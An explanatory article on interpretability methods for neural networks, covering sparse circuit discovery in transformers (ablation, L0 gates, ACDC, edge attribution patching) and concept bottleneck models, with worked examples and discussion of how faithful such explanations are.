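# Sparse subnetworks and concept bottlenecks as explanations of neural networks

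## Subnetworks, concepts and the tests an explanation must pass

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, over many examples until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the procedure but not the individual weights, and inspecting the weights does not show why the network answered as it did. *Interpretability* is the attempt to find out. Two approaches to it rely on sparsity, a limit on how many things may take part in an explanation. One looks for a small part of a trained network that suffices to produce a given behaviour. The other builds the network so that it must compute its output from a short list of concepts that people have named beforehand.

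Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put these approaches in different families in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They class the search for subnetworks as *mechanistic* interpretability, which studies the computation itself. Concept-based methods reveal or constrain what a network represents, and they count these as mechanistic only when someone also intervenes on the representation and observes the effect. With either approach, an explanation can be short and readable and still be wrong about the network.

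### The transformer as a graph

Much of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. That vector is the initial state of the *residual stream*, which runs through all the layers at that token's position. Each layer has several *attention heads* and one *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions, while the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Both "read" the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, the *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then normalises the logits into probabilities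 for the next token.

Components only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The paper also shows that merging a layer's heads into a single matrix product, as programmers usually do, is equivalent to running the heads in parallel and adding each one's result to the stream independently.

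This additivity is what lets researchers draw the model as a graph. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component *i* as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the token's original vector and fᵢ is whatever the component computes. Every earlier output is a separate term in the sum. Every earlier component therefore has its own connection, or *edge*, to component *i*, even when many layers lie between them. The components are the *nodes*, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A *circuit* is a subgraph, some of the nodes and some of the edges, which researchers offer as the explanation of one behaviour. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, recount, the first circuits connected features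 (properties of the input that a model encodes), and later work extended the term to connections between heads and MLPs.

### Why single neurons are often unreadable

The obvious candidate for a node smaller than a head or an MLP is a single neuron, which is one number inside an MLP. One could fairly label a neuron "blue" if its value were high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if turning it up pushed the output towards blue things. Many neurons don't meet this standard because they respond strongly to several things with no obvious connection. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*.

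The best-known account of polysemantic neurons comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others, and reading out one feature picks up some interference from those it overlaps with. This works well when features are rare. Suppose one dimension carries two features, one that pushes its value up and one that pushes it down. As long as the two seldom occur together, the sign shows which is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this case. A decoder that can set negative values to zero recovers nearly all the variation in both features as they become rarer, while any purely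 linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained.

Researchers have not settled whether superposition makes neurons polysemantic in large models. Shi and colleagues point out that even features at right angles to each other produce polysemantic neurons if their directions don't align with the neuron axes, and that polysemantic units also arise in networks with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. The 2022 study presents superposition as likely to generalise beyond toy models, but its findings on geometry and learning dynamics as much less certain. Under any of these accounts, a circuit diagram made of neurons may consist of parts that have no single meaning.

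### A running example

Researchers have tested most methods for finding circuits on a small task called *indirect object identification*. A model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave flowers to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They chose it because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The model is tiny and old by today's standards, so a circuit in it is better evidence about a method than about current systems. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier analyses are available for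 comparison.

An experiment on the task also needs a *corrupted prompt*, which keeps the sentence structure but removes the clue to the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the original names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave flowers to". No name occurs twice, so none is clearly the answer. Any difference inside the model between the two prompts is a candidate for the information that the task requires.

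One recurring measure is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 over 100,000 examples, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of examples, but this is a lenient standard because it leaves out every other word in the vocabulary. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that the model's accuracy was 79.7% in its own run.

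The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, takes in the whole vocabulary. For the full model's probabilities *p* and a circuit's probabilities *q* it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

with the sum running over every token *t*. It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and grows as they part. To see how it can disagree with the logit difference, imagine a model that gives "Mary" 0.50, "John" 0.02 and all other words together 0.48, and a circuit that gives them 0.25, 0.01 and 0.74. "Mary" is 25 times as probable as "John" in both, so the logit difference is identical. The KL divergence is about 0.15, because the circuit has moved a quarter of the probability to other words.

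### Removing a node, removing an edge

To test a circuit one has to switch off everything else. A *mask* records what stays: it is a list with one number for each part of the network, finally 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove". Its *L0* is the number of entries that are not zero, so the mask (1, 0, 1, 1) has an L0 of 3. (The word "finally" is there because training can search for a good mask, and along the way the entries may take values between 0 and 1.)

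Removing a part of a network, or *ablation*, requires choosing a replacement for its activation, since later components still take its output as input. *Zero ablation* replaces the activation with zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later nodes may depend on the usual level of a signal. They preferred *mean ablation*, which substitutes the part's average activation over a set of reference prompts, in their case prompts with three unrelated names. Averaging removes what varies across the prompts, such as which name a head is passing on, but preserves what is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. *Resample ablation* substitutes the part's activation on another input. Bhaskar and colleagues, for instance, take the replacement values from a run on the corrupted version of each prompt. The same circuit can score differently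 under different ablations.

A graph with four nodes is enough to show what these operations do. Let there be an input, a head A, a head B and an output. A reads the input, B reads A, and the output adds up what A and B have written. Suppose that A writes 3 when the prompt repeats a name and 1 when it does not, and that B writes double what it receives from A. On the original prompt the output is 3 + 6 = 9. On the corrupted prompt it is 1 + 2 = 3. Resample ablation then gives the following results on the original prompt:

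| Removed | B receives from A | B writes | Output receives from A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| node A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| edge from A to B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| edge from A to output | 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Removing node A replaces its value for every downstream node at once, while removing an edge replaces it for only one and leaves the other with the true value. Removing edges therefore shows which paths A's effect takes. Of the 6 points lost with A, 4 travelled through B and 2 went straight to the output. The edge losses add up to the node loss because every step in this graph is linear, but they need not in a real network. Zero ablation of A would reduce the output to 0, below its value on the corrupted prompt, because it also deletes the constant 1 that A writes on every prompt.

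Ablation can test two claims about a circuit. A circuit is *sufficient* if it still performs the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated, and *necessary* if the model fails when the circuit itself is ablated. Wang and colleagues tested a circuit of 26 attention heads for sufficiency and found that it retained 87% of the full model's logit difference. However, they ablated only attention heads and left all the MLPs running, so the circuit was not performing the behaviour entirely alone.

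Part of a network can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with two identical branches, where neither is necessary because either can produce the answer. They found something similar in GPT-2 small, where certain heads, which they named Name Mover Heads, copy the right name to the output. When they knocked out all of these heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

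### Concepts in place of parts

The second approach constrains how a network is built instead of searching inside a finished one. An ordinary image classifier trained to name bird species can use any features of the image that training finds useful. A *concept bottleneck model* must first predict a value for each concept on a list, such as "red wing", "black body" and "hooked beak", and then compute the species from those values alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) writes this as two functions. The *concept encoder*, ĉ = g(x), maps the image x to the concept values ĉ, and the *label predictor*, ŷ = f(ĉ), maps those values to the predicted species ŷ.

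The explanation of a decision is then the list of values. People can also change a value and have the model recompute its prediction, which is called a *concept intervention*. For example, if a wing lies in shadow and the encoder gives "red wing" a value of 0.1, a birdwatcher can set it to 1, and the model then predicts the species again.

All of this assumes, as Parisini and colleagues make explicit, that the concepts are well defined and that the model has learned them. If most of the red-winged birds in the training photographs sit among reeds, the encoder may learn to raise the "red wing" value when reeds are present, and the value then no longer measures what it is named for. Even if the encoder identifies red wings correctly, it might give 0.90 for one red-winged species and 0.95 for another. The label predictor could then tell the species apart by that difference, which is extra information,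 called *leakage*, that has nothing to do with whether a wing is red.

### Two meanings of faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model computes its output. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it computes the way the full model does. A concept bottleneck is faithful to the extent that each value represents the concept it is named after and the output depends only on those concepts.

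An ablation test that suits a circuit would be nearly useless on a concept bottleneck. The bottleneck's label predictor receives only the concept values, so those values must be sufficient for the answer, whatever they mean. The only doubt is whether they represent the concepts they are named after. With a circuit, researchers also have to test sufficiency. Ablation may show that a set of heads reproduces the behaviour, but a label such as "Name Mover" is an interpretation that researchers have to check by separate experiments.

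Papers on circuits also tend to use "faithfulness" more narrowly, to mean that the circuit's outputs match the model's. Wang and colleagues measure it by how close the circuit's average logit difference comes to the model's, and Bhaskar and colleagues by the KL divergence between the two sets of outputs. Two computations can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a good score is evidence of faithfulness in the full sense but not proof.

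A smaller explanation is therefore not necessarily a truer one. Small explanations are useful because a person can study 26 heads one at a time, but can't do the same for every head at every position. However, L0 measures only how many parts an explanation includes, not whether the model uses the parts left out. In the model with two identical branches, deleting one branch from the explanation halves its size and leaves its score unchanged, but makes it false.

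Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller, naive one that left out the backup copying heads, among others. The naive circuit's logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, against 0.46 for the larger circuit, so it looked slightly better on that measure. They then tested each circuit's *completeness* by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing what remained. A circuit that includes everything the model uses should deteriorate as the model does. The model held up far better than the naive circuit, so the naive circuit was clearly missing something. The larger circuit did well when they removed heads at random or one class at a time, but it was also incomplete, because a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap between circuit and model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

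A short list of concepts carries a related risk in a concept bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues identify an incomplete set of concepts as one of the main causes of leakage. If the list omits information that the answer requires, training can improve accuracy by encoding that information in the values of the remaining concepts.

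## Learning a sparse mask over a trained network

Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads of their circuit largely by manual inspection, which would be laborious to repeat for every behaviour of every model. One way to automate the search for a circuit is to use optimisation to find the mask with the lowest L0 among those that preserve the behaviour.

### Too many subsets to try

A mask with *n* entries has 2ⁿ possible settings. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a mask over them has about 2 × 10⁴³ settings, and testing a billion per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. Masks over neurons or single weights have far more entries. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the size of this search space the primary challenge for circuit discovery, since any subnetwork might be the right one.

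*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that a cleverer exact search is also difficult. A group of parts is a *blocking set* if every circuit that leaves out the whole group fails, so a working circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set. If the blocking sets are {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}, the smallest working circuit is {B, D}, assuming that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Choosing the fewest parts that include at least one from every blocking set is the minimum hitting set problem. It is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. Modern solvers often succeed in practice, but the blocking sets have to be found first.

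A method that takes less compute starts with the whole network and deletes connections one after another, keeping each deletion that leaves performance intact. *Foundational Challenges* warns that this can miss backup components, such as the copying heads in GPT-2 small.

### Gates on a frozen network

Gradient descent avoids testing subsets one by one. In ordinary training, an optimiser computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. To find a mask, researchers freeze the weights and train a *gate* for each part of the network instead. Lepori, Pavlick and Serre (2023), in *NeuroSurgeon*, offer this procedure as a software library for common models. If aᵢ is a part's normal activation and ãᵢ its replacement under ablation, the rest of the network receives

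zᵢ·aᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)·ãᵢ

where zᵢ is the gate, which serves as the part's entry in the mask.

A gate that can only be 0 or 1 gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because it can't change by a small amount. Gates that could settle anywhere between 0 and 1 would solve this, but they would leave parts half inside the circuit. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, made the gates random instead. They wanted to shrink networks during training, but the method works equally well with frozen weights. Gate *i* is open, meaning not zero, with probability πᵢ, and the optimiser adjusts these probabilities to minimise

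expected task loss + λ · (π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ)

The sum in brackets is the expected number of open gates, or expected L0, and λ is the penalty for each open gate. With λ = 0.001, a head is worth keeping if it lowers the task loss by 0.005, but not if it lowers it by only 0.0002. Raising λ gives a smaller circuit with a higher task loss. The penalty is the same for every open gate, whatever its value, so it does not shrink useful gates towards zero as a penalty on their size would.

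The penalty varies smoothly with the probabilities, but the task loss is harder to optimize because each draw still consists of 0s and 1s. Some gradient estimators, such as REINFORCE, can work from these draws alone. REINFORCE makes draws that scored well more likely, but Louizos and colleagues rejected it because its estimates vary too much from draw to draw.

### The hard concrete gate

Their solution was the *hard concrete* gate, which has one trainable parameter, θ. Each time the network runs, the computer produces a value for the gate in four lines:

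u = a random number between 0 and 1

s = σ( ( log(u / (1 − u)) + θ ) / β )

s̄ = 1.2·s − 0.1

z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

The first line supplies the noise. In the second, log(u / (1 − u)) turns u into a real number whose median is 0. Adding θ shifts the distribution, and the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps the result to between 0 and 1. The temperature β controls how strongly the values of s cluster near 0 and 1. As β approaches 0, the gate becomes a random choice between 0 and 1, and its useful gradient disappears.

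A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so a gate computed from only the first two lines would never close completely. The third line therefore stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, and the fourth sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

The chance that a gate is open follows directly. The stretched value is positive when s is above 0.1/1.2, or 1/12, and the sigmoid reaches 1/12 when its input is −log 11. Solving for u gives

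P(z > 0) = σ(θ + β·log 11)

Adding this probability over all the gates gives the expected L0, with no sampling needed.

Take β = 2/3 and θ = −2. The median draw is u = 0.5, whose logarithm term is 0, so s = σ(−3) = 0.047. Stretching gives −0.043, and clipping gives 0. Yet the formula gives a probability of σ(−2 + 1.60) = σ(−0.40), or about 0.40, that the gate is open. Higher draws open it:

| u | s | Stretched | Gate |
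|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.047 | −0.043 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.151 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.90 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| 0.98 | 0.945 | 1.034 | 1 |

Over many draws, this gate is exactly 0 about 60% of the time, exactly 1 about 3% of the time, and in between the other 37%. Only the in-between draws carry a gradient from the task loss back to θ, because a small change in θ doesn't change a clipped value. If the part is useful, those draws are enough to push θ up, so the gate opens more often. Without the noise, the gate would stay at 0 and receive no gradient from the task loss, however useful the part might be.

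After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise by replacing the random gate with min(1, max(0, 1.2·σ(θ) − 0.1)), which also omits β. For θ = −2 this gives 0.04. Such a fractional value is harmless if the aim is a compact network, but an explanation has to either include or exclude each part. Anyone looking for a circuit must therefore also round the gates to 0 or 1 and check that the behaviour remains.

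*ConSA* (2026) still uses these gates, in its case to decide which attention heads in a language model need access to the full text and which can use a restricted form of attention. It starts every θ at 5, which at the temperature in the example above would leave each gate open with a probability of 0.999. Training therefore begins from essentially the original model, and a head switches to restricted attention only if minimising the loss closes its gate. The same starting point makes sense in a circuit search, because a network with half its parts missing at random may give the optimiser little useful information about any of them.

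### Step gates with a surrogate gradient

Gates can also be trained without noise. A *step gate* is 1 when its parameter is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the network always runs with a definite set of parts. The slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the optimiser uses the slope of a sigmoid instead when it works backwards through the network. Researchers call this substitute a *surrogate gradient*, and the general trick the *straight-through estimator*.

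*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses it to select attention heads in a frozen language model. Each head has a soft score *s* between 0 and 1, and its gate is

m = hard(s) + s − stopgrad(s)

where hard(s) is 1 for the *k* heads with the highest scores and 0 for the rest, and stopgrad marks a value that the optimiser treats as a constant. In the forward direction the last two terms cancel, so the gate is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward direction, hard(s) and stopgrad(s) contribute no slope, which leaves only the slope of *s*. The circuit has exactly *k* heads at every step, so there is no λ to choose, although someone has to choose *k*.

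The surrogate gradient is biased because it estimates the effect of opening a gate slightly, while a step gate can only be fully open or fully closed. Suppose the task loss depends on one gate as (z − 0.4)². The loss is 0.16 with the gate closed and 0.36 with it open, so the gate should stay closed. But the slope is negative at z = 0, which pushes the gate open, and positive at z = 1, which pushes it closed again. The gate may flip back and forth without settling. Louizos and colleagues gave this bias as a reason for avoiding the straight-through estimator, and *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) adds that it can slow optimisation. How much the bias matters in a circuit search is an empirical question, and the best-known recent pruning results come from step gates.

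### How Gao and colleagues prune

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, look for circuits in small transformers trained on Python code, some ordinary and some with nearly all their weights at zero. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they look for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

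Their nodes are very small. A node may be an MLP neuron, one number in the vectors that an attention head uses, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has one step gate, which applies to all prompts and token positions. Closing the gate mean-ablates the node, replacing its value with its average over the pretraining data.

The parameter behind each gate must stay between −1 and 1. This limit matters because the sigmoid's slope fades away from the threshold, and a parameter that drifted to −20 would almost never come back. At a temperature of 1, the value with which the authors begin tuning, the slope is between 0.20 and 0.25 over the whole permitted range. A node that has left the circuit can therefore return if the task loss starts to favour it. The optimiser minimises

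task loss + c · k

where *k* is the number of open gates and *c* plays the part of λ.

After training, the circuit's size can be far from the smallest that meets the target loss. Gao and colleagues therefore find the final size, *k*, by bisection. They test a size midway between one that is too small and one that is larger than necessary, then repeat on the half where the loss crosses the target.

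They also recalibrate the output with a short optimisation that fits a scale and a shift to the final logits, because pruned circuits often have the wrong level of confidence. Suppose a circuit always gives the right token a higher logit than the wrong one, but only by 1. Between the two, the right token then has a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31, and the circuit misses the target. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the same nodes now meet the target. This adjustment keeps pruning from retaining nodes that only amplify the answer. However, the circuit then relies on a correction that is not part of it to meet the target, and they write that it is "unclear whether this is principled to do in general".

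The results depend on settings such as the learning rate, the penalty *c* and the temperature. For each combination of model and task, an automatic tuner tries settings in 32 rounds of 8 pruning runs, or 256 runs in total. The authors report that early rounds generally give poor results and later ones do dramatically better. A reported circuit size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and it depends on how thorough the search was. Even after tuning, a few nodes with negligible effect remain, and the authors removed these by hand from the circuits they studied closely.

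Learned gates found much smaller circuits at every target loss than a simpler method that keeps the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the loss. Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete gates for pruning but "were unable to beat" their own procedure with them. They report this in one sentence without measurements, so it is weak evidence that step gates are better in general. They report measurements only for a different use, training sparse weights from scratch, where hard concrete gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

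### Subnetwork probing and its reset-model control

A gate does not receive the input, but thousands of gates trained together on labelled examples could still learn something about the task. If they did, a mask's success could reflect what the mask learned in training rather than what the network already knew. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) designed a control for this in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*.

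Cao and colleagues wanted to know which grammatical properties a language model had learned in training. The standard method is *probing*, which trains a small classifier, usually an MLP, to predict the property from the model's activations. A weak probe can miss information that is present in a complicated form, while a strong one can learn the task on its own. Their *subnetwork probe* replaces the MLP with a mask that sets some of the model's weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Like the MLP probe, it also trains a simple output layer to turn the final activations into labels.

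The model was BERT, a 2018 language model with 12 layers and 110 million weights. The three tasks were part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on; dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically and names the relation; and named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations. Cao and colleagues used hard concrete gates. They kept λ at 0 for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held it constant. Their penalty averages over the gates rather than summing, so at the usual maximum of λ = 1, leaving every gate open adds 1 to the loss.

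One gate can control a single weight or many. Cao and colleagues count 72 weight matrices in BERT, each 768 by 768. The mask has 72 entries with one gate per matrix, 55,296 with one per neuron, and about 42 million with one per weight. Each entry takes one bit to store, while each parameter of the MLP probe is a real number that takes up to 32 bits, so the complexity of the two probes can be compared in bits. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at every level of complexity. It did well on tagging and parsing with only 72 bits, so removing whole matrices was enough for those tasks, whereas the MLP probe deteriorated badly at around 20,000 bits.

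For the control, Cao and colleagues repeated the search on BERT with its layers reset to random values, and again with the word vectors at the input reset as well. A random network has learned nothing, so a good probe should score poorly on it. The scores below are for masks over neurons:

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
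| | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entity recognition | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

On trained BERT, the subnetwork probe scored higher than the MLP probe on all three tasks, by 10 points in parsing. The results on the reset models only partly support the paper's summary, which says the subnetwork probe scored much lower than the MLP in both parsing and entity recognition. In entity recognition with everything reset, it scored 30.83 against the MLP's 53.25. In parsing, it was only 3 points lower with everything reset and no lower with just the layers reset. In part-of-speech tagging, it scored slightly higher than the MLP on both reset models. High tagging scores are unsurprising when only the layers are reset, because the intact word vectors identify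 each word and many words have a usual part of speech.

The strength of the penalty changes these results, so a control at one setting of λ is weak evidence about another. At a maximum λ of 25, the subnetwork probe did show a small advantage in tagging. It scored 90.66 on trained BERT and 68.65 with everything reset, against 90.25 and 69.16 for the MLP. At 125, the pruning was so severe that trained BERT scored 84.86, below the 86.10 of BERT with random layers.

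The positions of the surviving weights also suggest that the mask was following some structure created by training. In trained BERT, the surviving weights were concentrated in particular layers, with those for tagging lowest, then parsing, then entity recognition. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a classifier on each layer. When the layers were reset, the surviving weights were spread evenly.

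Even so, such a subnetwork is not a circuit for something BERT does. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, not to output parse trees. Cao and colleagues showed that a pruned BERT can produce parse trees from information the model contains, but not that the intact model uses this information when it fills in a word. The subnetworks are also too large to read, as Gao and colleagues point out.

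### Masks for compositional tasks

A more recent experiment shows how much a subnetwork can differ from its model. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or convert it into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the hard test sentences, they described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". Someone who understands the grammar can combine the familiar pieces in this new way, an ability linguists call *compositional generalisation*.

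The whole translation model got 47.0% of the new sentences right. Kumon and Yanaka then froze it, trained a hard concrete mask over its weights and rounded the mask to 0s and 1s. The resulting subnetwork scored 91.4% and was still almost perfect on familiar sentence types. For logical formulas, accuracy on the new sentences rose from 55.3% to 91.2%. When the phrase described the subject instead, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup", the whole translation model scored 0% and its subnetwork scored 57.0%, though the subnetwork's score varied widely between runs.

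The subnetwork for indirect objects relies partly on grammar and partly on something else, so it is not simply a correct grammatical procedure that the model's other weights drown out. Kumon and Yanaka tested this by erasing grammatical information from the activations, layer by layer, until no linear classifier could recover it. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end brought the subnetwork's accuracy close to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects lowered accuracy much less, whereas a procedure that used grammar alone should have failed completely. The non-grammatical solution appeared early in training, while the grammatical one continued to improve.

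The mask's training is another reason for caution. Kumon and Yanaka trained it on one part of the new sentences and tested it on another, so the mask, unlike the original model, was trained on correct answers for the construction being tested. It kept roughly 50–70% of the weights in each layer, which allows an enormous number of different selections. Kumon and Yanaka cite Cao and colleagues as evidence that masks learn little by themselves, but that control used other tasks and another model. *Winning the Lottery* describes a line of research that finds well-performing masks in networks with random weights.

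The choice of task loss also matters. Kumon and Yanaka optimised the mask for correct answers, and the resulting subnetwork performed much better than the full model. This counts against it as an explanation of the model's behaviour, because a faithful circuit would match the model, getting about 47% of the new sentences right and making the same mistakes on the rest.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained the mask to match the model's output probabilities instead. Their model edits strings of symbols in ten ways, such as copying, reversing, repeating or "echoing" them (writing the last symbol twice). They used gates without noise, σ(β·s), and raised β during training until each gate was practically 0 or 1. (Here a higher β makes the gate sharper, the reverse of its role in the hard concrete formula.) In four small transformers whose weights they had compiled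 from a known program, the method recovered every neuron of the true circuit. Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so this result doesn't show that the method always works.

The circuits kept between 13% of the trained model's activations, for copying a string, and 39%, for putting the second of two strings before the first. Each closely reproduced the model's output on its own task. The circuit for repeating a string also copied strings correctly in 90% of cases, while the circuit for copying could not repeat them. Mondorf and colleagues then combined the masks of two circuits, keeping any neuron that was in either one. The circuits for repeating and reversing echoed strings correctly in 6% and 0% of cases, but their union did so in 78%. They take this as a sign of some modularity, meaning that the model builds its operations from shared pieces. However, the union keeps more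 neurons than either circuit, and the whole model echoes strings almost perfectly, so some of the gain could come from restoring more of the model.

A circuit can match the model's outputs without being complete, as Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge. A backup part that changes nothing while the main part works does not reduce the loss, and keeping it adds a penalty of λ, so the optimiser removes it. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), which looks for circuits in transformers that process sound, counters this with a third term in its objective. The first two terms reward a circuit for being small and for reproducing the model's behaviour. The third penalises the circuit if everything outside it can still perform the task. In a model with two identical branches, a circuit containing only one would incur this penalty because the other could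 still perform the task, so the objective favours including both.

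## Finding the connections that matter

Most of the masks described so far select heads, neurons or weights. Researchers looking for circuits in language models now tend to select edges, and *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which extends edge circuits to image models, says the field has converged on them. Researchers prefer edges because a list of nodes doesn't show how the nodes work together. If a circuit consists of heads A and B, A may pass its result to B, or the two may write to the output independently. These are different algorithms, but they differ only in their edges. Keeping a node also keeps all its outgoing connections, including those that play no part in the behaviour.

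Searching over edges instead of nodes makes the search much larger. GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLPs but 32,491 edges, the figure given in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). An attention head has three separate inputs: its query and key determine which positions it draws on, and its value determines what it copies from them. Each input can receive the output of every earlier node. A head in the last layer has 144 possible sources for each input (the token's original vector, 132 heads and 11 MLPs), so it has 432 incoming edges. Over the whole model, 31,320 edges lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output.

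### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how researchers had found circuits by hand. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, decided what would count as a node, and then ablated one part after another until only the necessary ones remained. Automatic Circuit Discovery, or ACDC, automates the repeated ablation:

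1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold τ. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input. For each edge into a node, substitute the corrupted activation and measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the remaining graph's.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

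Suppose τ is 0.01 and the graph has reached a divergence of 0.050. An edge is removed if its removal raises the divergence to 0.053, but kept if its removal would raise it to 0.080. Working backwards also removes whole nodes. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so its incoming edges are removed too.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

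The result can depend on the order of the tests, as it did in one of their experiments. In the model with two identical branches from the first section, ACDC removes whichever branch it tests first and then has to keep the other. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so thousands of removals that each raise the divergence by 0.001 can produce a circuit whose output is very different from the model's. Every test requires running the model on all the prompts, so the amount of computation grows with the number of edges and the number of prompts.

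### Edge attribution patching: estimating every effect at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid the separate tests by estimating each edge's effect from a slope. Let L be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from node u to node v is

ΔL ≈ (ỹᵤ − yᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where yᵤ is u's output on the original prompt, ỹᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. One run on each prompt supplies all the outputs, and one backward pass supplies the gradient at every node, so the 32,491 scores require very little further computation. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, then keeps the *k* edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

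The formula assumes that L changes linearly as the edge goes from its original value to its corrupted one. Suppose an edge carries the value 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and L equals the edge's value up to a ceiling of 2.5. Corrupting the edge lowers L from 2.5 to 0. But L is flat at 5, so the slope there is 0 and EAP discards the edge. With KL divergence as the measure, this happens to every edge, because the unmodified model's divergence from itself is 0, which is the minimum, and the slope at a minimum is 0. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific measures.

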